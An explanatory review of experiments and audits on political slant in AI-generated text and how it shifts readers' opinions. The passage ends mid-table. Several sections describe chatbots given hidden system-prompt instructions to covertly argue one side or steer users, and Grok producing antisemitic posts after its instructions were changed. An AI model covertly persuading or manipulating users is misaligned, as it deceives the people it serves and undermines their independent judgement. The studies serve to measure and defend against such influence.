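The researchers chose two events that most Americans know little about. The first was the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when about 65,000 workers from several industries stopped work for five days. The second was the campaign of the Third World Liberation Front, a coalition of student groups that began in the San Francisco Bay Area in 1968. The students wanted universities to teach the histories and cultures of students of color, and their campaign led to the first Ethnic Studies departments.

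Each participant read about both events in one of four versions. One was the Wikipedia article, which the researchers lightly edited to match the length of the others. GPT-4o wrote the other three. For the default version, the system prompt told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, the system prompt contained questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, with liberal or conservative answers filled in. In the terms used here, the default version tests latent bias, and the liberal and conservative versions test prompted bias.

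All the versions were factually accurate, so GPT-4o could change only the emphasis and tone. To take an invented example, one writer might accurately say that 65,000 Seattle workers stopped work in solidarity in the country's first general strike. Another might say, just as accurately, that 65,000 people walked off the job in Seattle for five days and went back without a victory.

After reading, participants gave their opinions on current questions related to the events, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), with 3 as moderate and 4 as somewhat liberal, and averaged the scores across the two events.

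### Shifts of a tenth or two of a point

The table shows each group's average and its difference from the Wikipedia group as an effect size. The last column gives the chance that a random reader in each group holds a more liberal view than a random reader in the Wikipedia group, assuming opinions follow a bell curve.

| Version | Average opinion | Effect size (d) | Chance of a more liberal view |
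|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | 50% |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 | 54% |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 | 58% |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | 0.13, towards conservative | 46% |

The default version's effect is smaller than what is conventionally considered small. The shift of 0.1 points is equivalent to one reader in ten moving a full step on the scale and the rest not moving. Both averages are about halfway between "moderate" and "somewhat liberal", one below 3.5 and one above it, so Shu and colleagues make the shift sound larger than it is when they describe it as a move from a moderate stance to a somewhat liberal one.

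The estimate is also imprecise. With about 480 readers per version, the true effect of the default text could be between almost zero and a d of about 0.27. The evidence that the liberal version had an effect is much stronger, since chance would produce a difference that large less than one time in a thousand. Opinions differed by about 0.3 points between readers of the liberal and conservative versions, or a d of roughly 0.4. That is close to Druckman's result for two opposed statements about federal aid attributed to Colin Powell.

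### Results for liberals, moderates and conservatives

Shu and colleagues also estimated each version's effect separately for self-reported liberals, moderates and conservatives. The liberal version moved all three groups towards liberal opinions by similar amounts (0.21, 0.18 and 0.19 points). The conservative version moved conservatives 0.17 points towards conservative opinions but had no statistically significant effect on moderates or liberals.

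The default version had no statistically significant effect on any of the three groups. This could easily happen even if the effect in the headline result is real. If the sample split evenly by ideology, each comparison would involve only about 160 readers of each text and would detect a true shift of 0.1 points roughly one time in four.

A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect", is harder to dismiss. It gave moderate support to "no effect" of the default version among liberals, moderates and conservatives. If the default version had no effect in any of these groups, it would have none overall, and the overall difference would be due to chance. For example, the Wikipedia group might have happened to include a few more conservatives. But the result of such an analysis depends on how large an effect the analyst expects beforehand. If the analyst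 expects a large effect, the data can favor "no effect" even when there is a real shift of 0.1 points.

The default version probably moved average opinion a little, but the experiment needs to be repeated with more readers. It can't show whose opinions moved, so it does not show that a neutral request to a chatbot makes conservatives more liberal.

The difference between the two prompted versions is also hard to explain. Motivated reasoning, people's tendency to accept what fits their beliefs and resist what doesn't, would explain why liberals ignored the conservative version, but not why the liberal version moved conservatives about as far as it moved liberals.

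Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instruction may have conflicted with the model's own leaning, while the liberal instruction agreed with it. If so, the conservative text might have been framed less strongly. This would fit the summaries of news articles that Kennedy and colleagues collected, in which GPT-5 hit a left-leaning target far more often than a right-leaning one.

### What readers remembered, and whether labels mattered

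A companion paper by Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), *Generating the Past*, covers what people learned from the texts. Its larger experiment appears to be the same one, with the same events, the same four versions and the same final number of participants (1,912). The researchers recruited 2,410 people in the spring of 2024 and dropped 402 who did not finish, as well as those who spent less than 30 seconds on a text. The published exclusions would leave 1,893 people, but the difference is too small to matter. Dropout rates were similar across versions, so dropouts are unlikely to explain the differences between them.

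Participants answered three factual questions about each event, and every version of the text contained the answers. Readers of the default GPT-4o text answered more questions correctly than Wikipedia readers (d = 0.48). Ignoring ties, a random reader of the GPT-4o text would outscore a random Wikipedia reader about 63% of the time. The effect size was the same in a smaller experiment with 193 people, which compared a ChatGPT summary of the Seattle strike with a blog post by experts at the University of Washington. But in that experiment, the researchers had given ChatGPT the quiz questions and answers and told it to cover them.

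Karell and colleagues suspect that the model's texts are easier to read. The texts had shorter sentences than Wikipedia's and scored better on two standard readability measures, but eight texts are too few to confirm this.

Readers of the deliberately slanted liberal and conservative versions also remembered more facts than Wikipedia readers, and readers of the conservative version did slightly better than readers of the other two GPT-4o versions. Slanted text can therefore teach facts well, and an editor who checked only whether readers understood and remembered the facts would have preferred all three GPT-4o versions to Wikipedia's.

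The researchers told half of the participants whether a person or an AI had written the texts. Disclosure made no significant difference to how much people remembered. The main text of the article on opinions does not compare the opinions of participants who were told with those of participants who were not, so it does not show whether disclosure weakened the default version's effect.

The closest evidence comes from messages meant to persuade. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on policy messages written by AI. According to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*, about 1,500 Americans read messages on four topics, including geoengineering, with a label naming an AI author, a label naming a human author or no label. The AI label did not make the messages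 less persuasive.

A byline that reads "written with AI" differs from a warning about political bias because it gives readers no reason to suspect that the text leans in either direction. DiGiuseppe and Robison weakened a chatbot's influence by telling people that the chatbot was biased against their party, but their strongest warning included a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from the other side.

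### Wikipedia as the comparison

The experiment measures every effect relative to reading Wikipedia. This is the right comparison for one practical purpose, estimating how reading an AI summary instead of Wikipedia affects people's opinions. When Karell and colleagues searched Google for the Seattle strike, an AI summary appeared above Wikipedia, the first ordinary result.

The experiment can't show that GPT-4o's text is slanted and Wikipedia's is not. Karell and colleagues write that they do not believe any source, including Wikipedia, can be unbiased. The experiment also lacked a control group that read nothing, so GPT-4o's default text might have made people more liberal, Wikipedia's might have made them more conservative, or both might have moved them in the same direction by different amounts.

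The midpoint between the two prompted versions' averages, about 3.52, is another possible baseline. The default version is 0.05 points to the liberal side of it, and Wikipedia is 0.05 points to the conservative side. This midpoint isn't truly neutral either, especially if the conservative instruction worked less well than the liberal one. But the choice of baseline affects both how slanted the default version appears and whether Wikipedia appears slanted at all.

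The texts also differed in clarity, which may explain some of the difference in opinion. Readers who take in more of the strikers' reasons may sympathise with them more, even if the writer has not favoured them. Clarity can't explain all the results, because the conservative version was just as easy to learn from and moved opinions the other way. But it could explain part of the small gap in opinion between readers of Wikipedia and readers of the default version. To rule this out, researchers could ask GPT-4o to rewrite the Wikipedia article in plainer sentences without changing its emphasis, and use that as the comparison.

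### Two left-wing causes and one older model

Both events were protests for causes that the American left supports, so a model that wrote sympathetically about protesters of any kind would seem to have a liberal slant. Including a tax revolt or an anti-abortion march would have helped test for this, because sympathy for those protesters would have moved readers in a conservative direction.

Shu and colleagues partly address this with additional tests, in which GPT-4o also tended to produce liberal framing by default for a wide range of similar events, including protests against unions and race riots against Black Americans. The result for anti-union protests suggests that the model does not simply favour whoever is protesting. The result for race riots is less informative, because few conservatives today would object to an account that condemned them. These tests examined only the texts,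 not their effect on readers' opinions.

Another weakness is that all the readers of the default version read the same two texts, and the statistics account for chance differences among readers but not among texts. If GPT-4o had happened to produce an unusually sympathetic account of the strike, it would have affected 480 readers. The additional tests make this explanation less likely, as do the similar results for each event separately.

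GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and its slant may not be typical even of models from that period. GPT-4o itself showed little lean in the news articles that Yoo and Shin collected. Huang and colleagues gave open models equal amounts of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news to summarise. With Meta's Llama 3 models, 50% to 56% of the output leaned right, whereas a third of a balanced summary would. The smaller Qwen2.5 models leaned left, and the largest leaned towards the centre-right. The classifier behind these figures is crude, but its errors can't easily explain the differences between models. If readers switched from GPT-4o to another model, their opinions might shift less, or in the opposite direction.

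The choice of obscure events probably made the effect larger. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Karell said there had been "a good chance" of finding no effect. He thinks the experiment would probably have found none with famous events such as the attacks of September 11, 2001, because people already have firm opinions about them. News falls between obscure and famous events, because most readers have a settled view on immigration but few have one on a recent vote about a homeless shelter.

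The researchers measured opinions immediately after the reading, so the experiment does not show whether the shift lasted until the next day. If the opinion and recall results come from one experiment, participants knew by the second text that a quiz would follow, and they may have read that text more closely than people usually read a chatbot's answer.

### Whether small effects add up

In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Karell calls the effects "modest" but says they could compound if somebody often uses chatbots for factual information. He told Dolan that further research would be needed to find out whether they do. The experiment gave each person two texts on one occasion.

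Simple addition would produce absurd results. If every text moved opinion by 0.1 points and nothing faded, ten texts would take the average reader from 3.47 to about 4.5, halfway between "somewhat liberal" and "extremely liberal". A more realistic calculation lets part of the effect fade between one text and the next. If each text adds a shift *s*, and a share *k* of the accumulated shift survives until the next text, the total approaches

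$$s + sk + sk^2 + \dots = \frac{s}{1-k}$$

If half of the effect survives each time, repeated shifts of 0.1 level off at a total of 0.2 points. If 90% survives, they level off at a full point. The total therefore depends heavily on *k*, which Shu and colleagues did not measure.

The closest thing to a direct test is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and 3,160 registered voters used it for four weeks before the test began. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants' chatbot had no such instructions.

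After eight weeks, the secret instructions had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Weekly surveys found no detectable effect at any stage and no clear growth over time. Before the test, some participants had used the chatbot in ways that offered more openings for the subject. The third of participants with the most openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest (1.87 compared with 0.78), but their opinions moved no further. By comparison, a single conversation in which the chatbot argued its case openly moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations.

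These results are evidence against a cumulative effect, but weaker evidence than the experiment's eight-week length suggests. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and the subject never came up for 40% of the participants whose chatbot had secret instructions. For most of the others it came up a few times, usually as a brief aside, whereas Shu and colleagues' participants read whole texts about strikes and student protests. The experiment shows that a chatbot has few natural chances to press a view on one issue, but it provides little evidence about the effect of reading a slanted account of that issue every day.

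In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had instructed to praise social media to some of them. The praise raised opinions of social media by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the difference was still 0.101, or 60% of the original, which gives a rough estimate of *k*. If the same share of a 0.1-point shift survived, and a person read one new text every three weeks, the total shift would level off at 0.25 points. This assumes that every text bears on the same opinion and that the tenth has as much effect as the first, and both assumptions favor a larger total.

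People may encounter relevant texts even less often than that. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in September 2026, about 5.75% of which touched on politics, public policy or social issues. At that rate, someone who had ten conversations a week would reach such subjects about once every two weeks, and usually a different one each time.

Latent bias might build up in a way that this kind of experiment can't detect. The secret instructions concerned one policy and pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions. A default lean could shift answers about strikes, school curricula and taxes towards the same side, and so move a person's general outlook while barely changing any single opinion. Users might also be less suspicious of it. Participants with the secretly instructed chatbot were slightly more likely to call it biased and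 less willing to keep using it, which would limit how much it could persuade them over time. A model with a mild lean that nobody asked for wouldn't have to steer conversations towards a chosen subject, so its users would have less to notice.

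## Experiments with deliberately slanted summaries and chatbots

Readers of GPT-4o's default accounts of two protests gave slightly more liberal answers than Wikipedia readers, with an effect size of 0.14. When researchers tell a model which side to take, the effects are usually larger, from about 0.25 for a short summary on a search page to 0.4 or more for a conversation. Participants in these experiments on prompted bias mostly don't know about the instructions. Studies such as *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead test chatbots that openly try to win over voters.

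### One-sided summaries on a search page

For *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues built mock search pages on four debated health topics: raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified food. Each page listed, in random order, four results that stressed benefits, four that stressed harms and four that were neutral. In April 2025, 2,004 American adults each looked at one page. About 400 saw only the results. The rest also saw a 100-word AI summary, either at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o had written the summary from the same results, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

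Everything in the summary also appeared elsewhere on the page, so the experiment isolates the effect of emphasis unusually well. Some of the claims were false, but people without a summary saw the same claims, and the groups spent about the same time on the page. The researchers corrected the false claims afterwards.

The table shows how far each kind of summary moved people in its own direction, compared with the page that had no summary.

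| Outcome | Summary of benefits (d) | Summary of harms (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Intention to use the product | 0.09, not significant | 0.21 |
| Views on policy | 0.04, not significant | 0.23 |

Each shift in attitude is about 0.4 points on a six-point scale. Xu and colleagues report that summaries influenced all three outcomes, but their main tests combine summaries that stress benefits with those that stress harms. Summaries of benefits alone improved people's opinion of something like raw milk, but did not clearly make them more likely to drink it or to oppose restrictions on it. The two kinds of summary did not differ significantly in strength for any outcome, so this doesn't establish that stressing harms works better.

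Moving a harm summary from the middle of the page to the top increased its effect on attitudes by 0.17. The increase for a benefit summary was 0.10, which could be chance. Position made no clear difference to intentions or policy views. If the two positions are weighted equally, a harm summary had an effect of about 0.35 at the top and 0.18 in the middle, so a less prominent position weakens the influence but doesn't remove it.

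Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the topic and on people who generally trusted AI. Summaries of harms changed attitudes about equally at every level of familiarity and trust, although they changed intentions and policy views more among people with more trust in AI. These patterns are weaker evidence than the main results because the researchers couldn't assign familiarity or trust at random, and participants rated both only after seeing the page, which may have changed their ratings.

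None of the four topics is mainly a partisan issue, so the experiment shows how one-sided emphasis can affect readers rather than how partisan framing does. Many people probably care less about sweeteners than about abortion, which would make their views on sweeteners easier to change.

### Conversations with liberal and conservative chatbots

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested partisan slant in conversation by randomly assigning each of 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. All three ran on GPT-3.5, and the software added a hidden instruction to every message. The liberal instruction told the model to respond as a "radical left US Democrat" and to support or oppose the topic under discussion, while avoiding words such as "liberal" that would reveal the slant. The conservative instruction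 mirrored this, and the neutral one described a citizen with no particular view.

In the opinion task, people rated two obscure policies, exchanged 3 to 20 messages with the chatbot about each, and rated them again. Conservatives usually support one of the policies (either covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage, or acting alone in foreign affairs), and liberals usually support the other (either multifamily housing or the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife-protection law). Most people used the chatbot like a search engine, and 81% of opening messages asked what the policy was.

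Fisher and colleagues report each shift as a coefficient β from a logistic regression, which measures a difference in log-odds. An approximate conversion makes it comparable with the other experiments:

$$d \approx \frac{\sqrt{3}}{\pi}\,\beta \approx \frac{\beta}{1.81}$$

For Democrats who discussed a conservative policy with the conservative chatbot, β was 0.98, so their odds of a bigger move to the right were about 2.7 times as high as with the neutral chatbot. This β converts to a d of about 0.54. The table lists the converted figures for every group.

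| Policy usually supported by | Participants | Liberal chatbot | Conservative chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | Democrats | 0.47 to the left | 0.54 to the right |
| Conservatives | Republicans | 0.44 to the left | no significant effect |
| Liberals | Democrats | no significant effect | 0.80 to the right |
| Liberals | Republicans | no significant effect | 0.78 to the right |

People therefore moved towards the views of a chatbot from the other side, which theories of motivated reasoning would not predict. But they had few settled opinions to defend on these topics, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot could shift opinions in the same way on abortion or guns.

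The conservative chatbot probably failed to move Republicans on conservative policies because they already supported them. The liberal chatbot failed on liberal policies because the neutral chatbot also moved both parties to the left on them, so there was little room for the liberal one to do more. Latent bias in GPT-3.5 could explain the neutral chatbot's effect, or participants may have moved left because they learned that an unfamiliar law protects wildlife. A group that read a plain encyclopedia entry would have helped separate the two explanations.

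The same shift makes the effects of about 0.8 look too large. If the neutral chatbot moved people left, comparing it with the conservative one is close to comparing two chatbots with opposite slants. The estimates are also rough, because only about 50 people from each party used each chatbot. The effect estimated at 0.54, for instance, could really be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.9.

In the budget task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money among public safety, veterans' services, schools and welfare. They proposed a split, received the chatbot's comments, discussed the split with it and settled on a final version. Democrats with the conservative chatbot took 5.7 percentage points of the budget from schools and 2.7 from welfare, and gave 5.5 to veterans and 3.0 to public safety. Republicans with the liberal chatbot took 6.6 points from public safety and 1.8 from veterans, and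 gave 5.0 to schools and 3.4 to welfare. Of the 16 comparisons with the neutral chatbot (two parties, two slanted chatbots and four services), 12 were statistically significant.

Much of this influence may have come from framing. An analysis using GPT-4 as a judge found no significant difference between the chatbots in their persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority or repetition. But it found that the conservative chatbot talked more about security and the safety of citizens, and the liberal one more about fairness and economics. The hidden instructions also named the two services that should get more money, however, and 48% of participants asked the chatbot what it thought of the budget, so some of them may simply have taken its advice.

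Fisher and colleagues also conclude that people who know more about AI are slightly less affected by slant. The evidence for this is thin, resting on participants' ratings of their own knowledge and one clearly significant result, for Democrats discussing conservative policies. The paper describes AI knowledge as a control variable in the regression, so its coefficient shows that more knowledgeable Democrats moved further left on average, whichever chatbot they had. To show that knowledge protects people, the analysis would have to compare the slanted chatbots' effect on people who know more with their effect on people who know less.

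### Choosing the facts and choosing the tone

Neither of these experiments separates the choice of facts from the way a text presents them. Amir Tohidi and Samar Haider of the University of Pennsylvania designed one that does, described in *Investigating the Impact of Media Bias on News Readers* (Gardiner, Tohidi and Haider, 2024). Their pilot concerned the US Federal Reserve's decision to raise interest rates in March 2023. GPT-4 labelled every sentence in the published coverage as a fact, an opinion or a quotation, and as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers then removed duplicates and had GPT write new articles from the remaining sentences.

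The researchers varied the choice of facts by giving the model 16 positive facts or 16 negative ones. They varied the presentation by holding the facts fixed, adding four quotations and opinions with the desired tone, and telling the model to write in that tone. Each factor also had a neutral setting, which made nine combinations. They dropped the two that paired positive facts with a negative presentation or the reverse, since such articles hardly exist in practice. They then randomly assigned readers to one of the other seven.

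One article with a slight bias of either kind changed how readers saw the event, and negative articles influenced them more than positive ones. The account of the pilot doesn't include effect sizes or the number of readers, so it can't show whether facts or tone matter more. The final version, *Rethinking news framing with large language models* (Tohidi, Haider and Watts, 2025), supports the finding about tone. According to Hoxha and Qirici's *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026), it found that presentation can influence readers' perceptions even when the facts stay the same.

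So an editor can't rely only on checking a generated story for missing facts. The right-leaning report on the homeless shelter omits the second-year police figure, which is a choice of facts, but it also says "overrode the objections", which is a choice of presentation. Restoring the figure wouldn't change that wording. However, the pilot's categories don't translate directly into partisan slant, because a gloomy article about interest rates could hurt whichever party is in power. The pilot's versions with "the same facts" also differed in more than wording, since a quotation from a worried economist gives the reader an extra reason to worry.

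### Writing suggestions that take a side

A model can also influence people while they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one answer. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

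The main follow-up, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), reports two experiments. In one, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in schools. According to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), some participants saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 of about 24 words each that favoured testing. They could accept a suggestion by pressing the tab key. Another group read a list of the model's arguments before writing, and a control group had no help.

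People given the slanted suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than the control group on a five-point scale. If individual answers had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, that is a Cohen's d of roughly 0.4. The suggestions also had more effect than the list of arguments. That difference is better evidence that taking part matters than a comparison between Xu and colleagues' search pages and Fisher and colleagues' chatbots, which differ in topic, model and strength of slant as well as format.

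About 30% of the participants who saw suggestions accepted none of them, yet their opinions shifted too. They were not a random group, so the size of their shift is uncertain. But people who reject every suggestion are probably more likely than others to disagree with the suggestions, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

In the other experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions and, weeks later, wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Opinions again moved towards the suggestions, while the control group's did not change.

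These suggestions were much blunter than the framing in most news stories. In one example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the model completed the sentence by saying that the death penalty "should be illegal in America" because it violates the Constitution. This is an open argument for one side, and it presents a disputed legal claim as fact. Still, about three-quarters of participants with AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

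*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how people can be influenced by ideas they are free to refuse. Participants accepted only suggestions they agreed with, but the assistant's suggestions had already determined which ideas they would consider. For example, a writer who sees three good arguments for testing may agree with all of them and never consider the arguments against. The study doesn't prove cause and effect, but its account resembles the Klan experiments, in which a news story changed which consideration people thought important.

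### When warnings work

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message measurably reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," co-author Mor Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

Other researchers had more success with chatbots. For *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), Orchinik and Rand ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, or one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Both models were instructed to change the participant's mind. Some participants first read a short warning that language models sound confident, can be prompted to "persuade or manipulate", and may emphasise one side of an issue.

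Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48%, plus or minus about 11 percentage points. This figure depends on how they combined the results. On a 100-point scale, the warnings removed about 2 points from an average change of about 8, which is closer to a quarter. Some of those 8 points may not be persuasion, because the chatbot nearly always argued against the person's starting position, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time anyway. The warnings may therefore have removed more than a quarter of the real persuasion.

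In the Grok experiment, some people also learned which way the chatbot would argue, but this made no significant difference. The warnings also did not significantly lower people's trust in AI generally.

The result is similar to the 28% reduction that DiGiuseppe and Robison achieved by telling people that ChatGPT was biased against their party. A lighter version of their message, without the photograph of Sam Altman, achieved a 23% reduction. Both had more effect than a message about bias in no particular direction. That message also said that AI companies try to correct the problem, which may have reassured people.

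Warnings may have failed for writing suggestions for two reasons. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who read their strongest warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot. Users can't argue with a suggestion in the middle of a sentence in the same way, because they are busy composing and the text appears as their own. The writing experiment may also have been too small. If its 1,097 participants split evenly between a control group, an unwarned group and two groups that learned of the bias, each group had about 270 people, and the study could easily miss a reduction of a quarter.

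Noticing slant without a warning may not protect people either. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, 54% of the people given a slanted chatbot recognised its bias, and the researchers found no sign that the chatbot influenced them less than those who did not. The groups were again small, and people may have noticed the bias only after it had affected them.

A warning can also reduce the influence of accurate information, as it did in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. Orchinik and Rand tested only political topics with reasonable arguments on both sides, and they leave open whether their warning would also make people resist good information. A news organisation that put a general warning on every generated summary might reduce the influence of fair summaries as well as slanted ones.

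### From a chosen slant to everyday output

The table compares the experiments on opinion, with GPT-4o's default historical accounts included for contrast.

| Experiment | Who chose the slant | Format | Issues | Effect (d) | Measured again later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | researchers | reading a search page | four health debates | 0.25 and 0.27 | no |
| Fisher and colleagues, opinion task | researchers | conversation | four obscure policies | 0.4 to 0.8 where significant | no |
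| Tohidi and Haider, pilot | researchers | reading a news article | interest rates | not given | none described |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | researchers | writing with suggestions | school testing and four other issues | roughly 0.4 | no |
| Shu and colleagues, default version | nobody | reading a history | two protests | 0.14 | no |

These effects show what a slanted text can do to someone who reads it once and answers questions straight away. To estimate the influence of ordinary output, one also has to know how often the output is slanted and in which direction. If a fully slanted text moves its readers by *d*, the average shift across all readers is about

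$$d \times (\text{share of texts leaning left} - \text{share leaning right})$$

In the audit of browser summaries, a quarter of Edge's summaries had a slant, and 63% of those leaned left. So about 16% of all Edge's summaries leaned left and 9% leaned right, a difference of 6.5 percentage points. If each slanted summary shifted readers as much as Xu and colleagues' summaries did (d = 0.26), the average shift would be 0.26 × 0.065, or about 0.02 standard deviations to the left. An experiment with 2,000 people would have almost no chance of detecting it.

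This calculation is only illustrative, because it applies a result about health topics to political news and assumes that readers see a random mixture of summaries. Someone who mostly reads one side's articles would repeatedly see summaries slanted in the same direction. The average would also hide a model's consistent slant on any single topic.

The experimental texts were also more one-sided than most everyday output. An ordinary summary of Xu and colleagues' search page would probably mention both benefits and harms, because the results covered both equally. Fisher and colleagues chose topics that few people knew about and required at least three messages on each. Outside the laboratory, people can open another page, ask a different chatbot or stop reading.

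The results apply more directly to chatbots that somebody has slanted on purpose. Fisher and colleagues slanted theirs with a few sentences of hidden instructions, and any company that runs a chatbot could put similar instructions in its system prompt.

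## Grok, US federal policy and company tests of neutrality

In July 2025, xAI publicly changed Grok's system prompt, and the chatbot's political answers changed with it. Later that month, the US government made political neutrality a condition for the language models it buys. OpenAI and Anthropic published their own neutrality tests in the autumn. Owners, officials and testers have each had to decide what counts as neutral, and they have not agreed.

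### xAI's instructions to Grok

xAI publishes much of Grok's system prompt. On July 6, 2025, it added a line under which answers "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided the claims were well substantiated. Another line told Grok to assume that subjective views from the media were biased. Two days later, Grok's account on the social network X praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic claims and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed the line about political incorrectness, and a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's answers.

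In its apology on July 12, xAI instead blamed a code change, live for 16 hours, that had brought back old instructions. One told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and another described it as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". xAI said the underlying model was not at fault. Outsiders can't tell how much each set of instructions contributed.

The *New York Times* put 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of its instructions and reported the results in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025). By July 11, the answers had moved right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and left on about a third, mostly those about social issues. Musk had also apologised for an answer that named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and the next day Grok named low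 fertility rates instead. An owner can therefore change what a chatbot emphasises almost overnight, but not very precisely.

### Six models before Sweden's election

A year later, Bruinsma and colleagues tested whether Grok still stood out. They took 97 policy proposals from three Swedish websites that match voters with parties, and added ten of their own. Between July 30 and August 12, 2026, they asked six models to write about each proposal in 77 ways, including speeches, policy briefs and social media captions. Each request had neutral, positive and negative versions, which produced about 148,000 texts.

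A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each text from +2 (only arguments for the proposal) to −2 (only arguments against). A model's position is its average score on the neutral version. When asked about introducing a third legal gender, for example, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts wholly in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 wholly against, and refused three times:

$$\frac{2(11) + 1 - 17 - 2(20)}{74} = -0.46$$

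The table compares Grok with the average of the other five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Large and OpenAI's GPT Chat Latest).

| Proposal | Grok | Other five |
|---|---|---|
| Make health and school staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Allow the deportation of dual citizens | +1.55 | +0.68 |
| Allow prison sentences for children | +1.40 | +0.63 |
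| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |

The other five models appear to support both repealing the Gender Recognition Act and adding a third gender, an odd combination that is probably due to the wording of the requests. For example, the "neutral" request about the euro was for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt it, so a model that followed the instruction would write in favour. No model wrote mostly against any proposal.

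Grok also wrote one-sided texts more readily than most models. On 50 of the 107 proposals, more than half of its texts were wholly favourable, compared with 2 proposals for GPT. Some of its high scores on crime and migration could therefore result from following instructions. But that can't explain its opposition to a third gender or its overall position, which was further from the socialist Left Party and closer to the nationalist Sweden Democrats than any other model's.

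Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) sums up the rest of the results in its title. "Middle ground" here means that the models mostly matched no party closely, which is different from sharing the opinions of centrist voters. The researchers coded each party's view as 1 or 2 points for or against a proposal, never as zero, so a model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and nearest to whichever party held the mildest views. All the measured distances fell between 1.45 and 1.92. The Social Democrats were nominally closest to all six models, but no difference between parties was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

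Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects Grok's results with Musk's stated wish to bring the model closer to his own views. The study can't confirm this, because the researchers did not vary anything that xAI controls. They accessed the models through an API and sent one prompt at a time, so the public chatbot's system prompt probably did not affect the results. If xAI caused the difference, it more likely did so through training than through instructions like those of July 2025. The researchers also had not finished their planned check of the model judge against human scorers when the paper appeared.

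The same companies' models produced different results in other tests. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini favoured the left. In the *Washington Post* test, however, Grok leaned left. GPT-5.5 was mostly one-sided in that test, whereas the GPT model in the Swedish study wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of 107 proposals. The tests differed in country, task and permitted length, so any claim that Grok leans right or GPT leans left needs to name the test.

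### The developer's country and the user's language

Governments can also influence slant through the companies they supervise and the text they allow people to publish. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) compared two American models (GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3) with two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3). They grouped 13,374 news articles by subject and chose 60 issues, half about China and half about the United States. Combining these with 100 writing tasks, three versions and two languages gave 36,000 prompts for each model.

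They tested six models as judges on 500 texts that people had labelled, and chose one. The chosen model had an F1 score of 0.81 out of 1 and did about equally well in English and Chinese. The table shows the share of favourable texts minus the share of unfavourable ones, in percentage points, calculated from the published results.

| Model | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
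|---|---|---|---|---|
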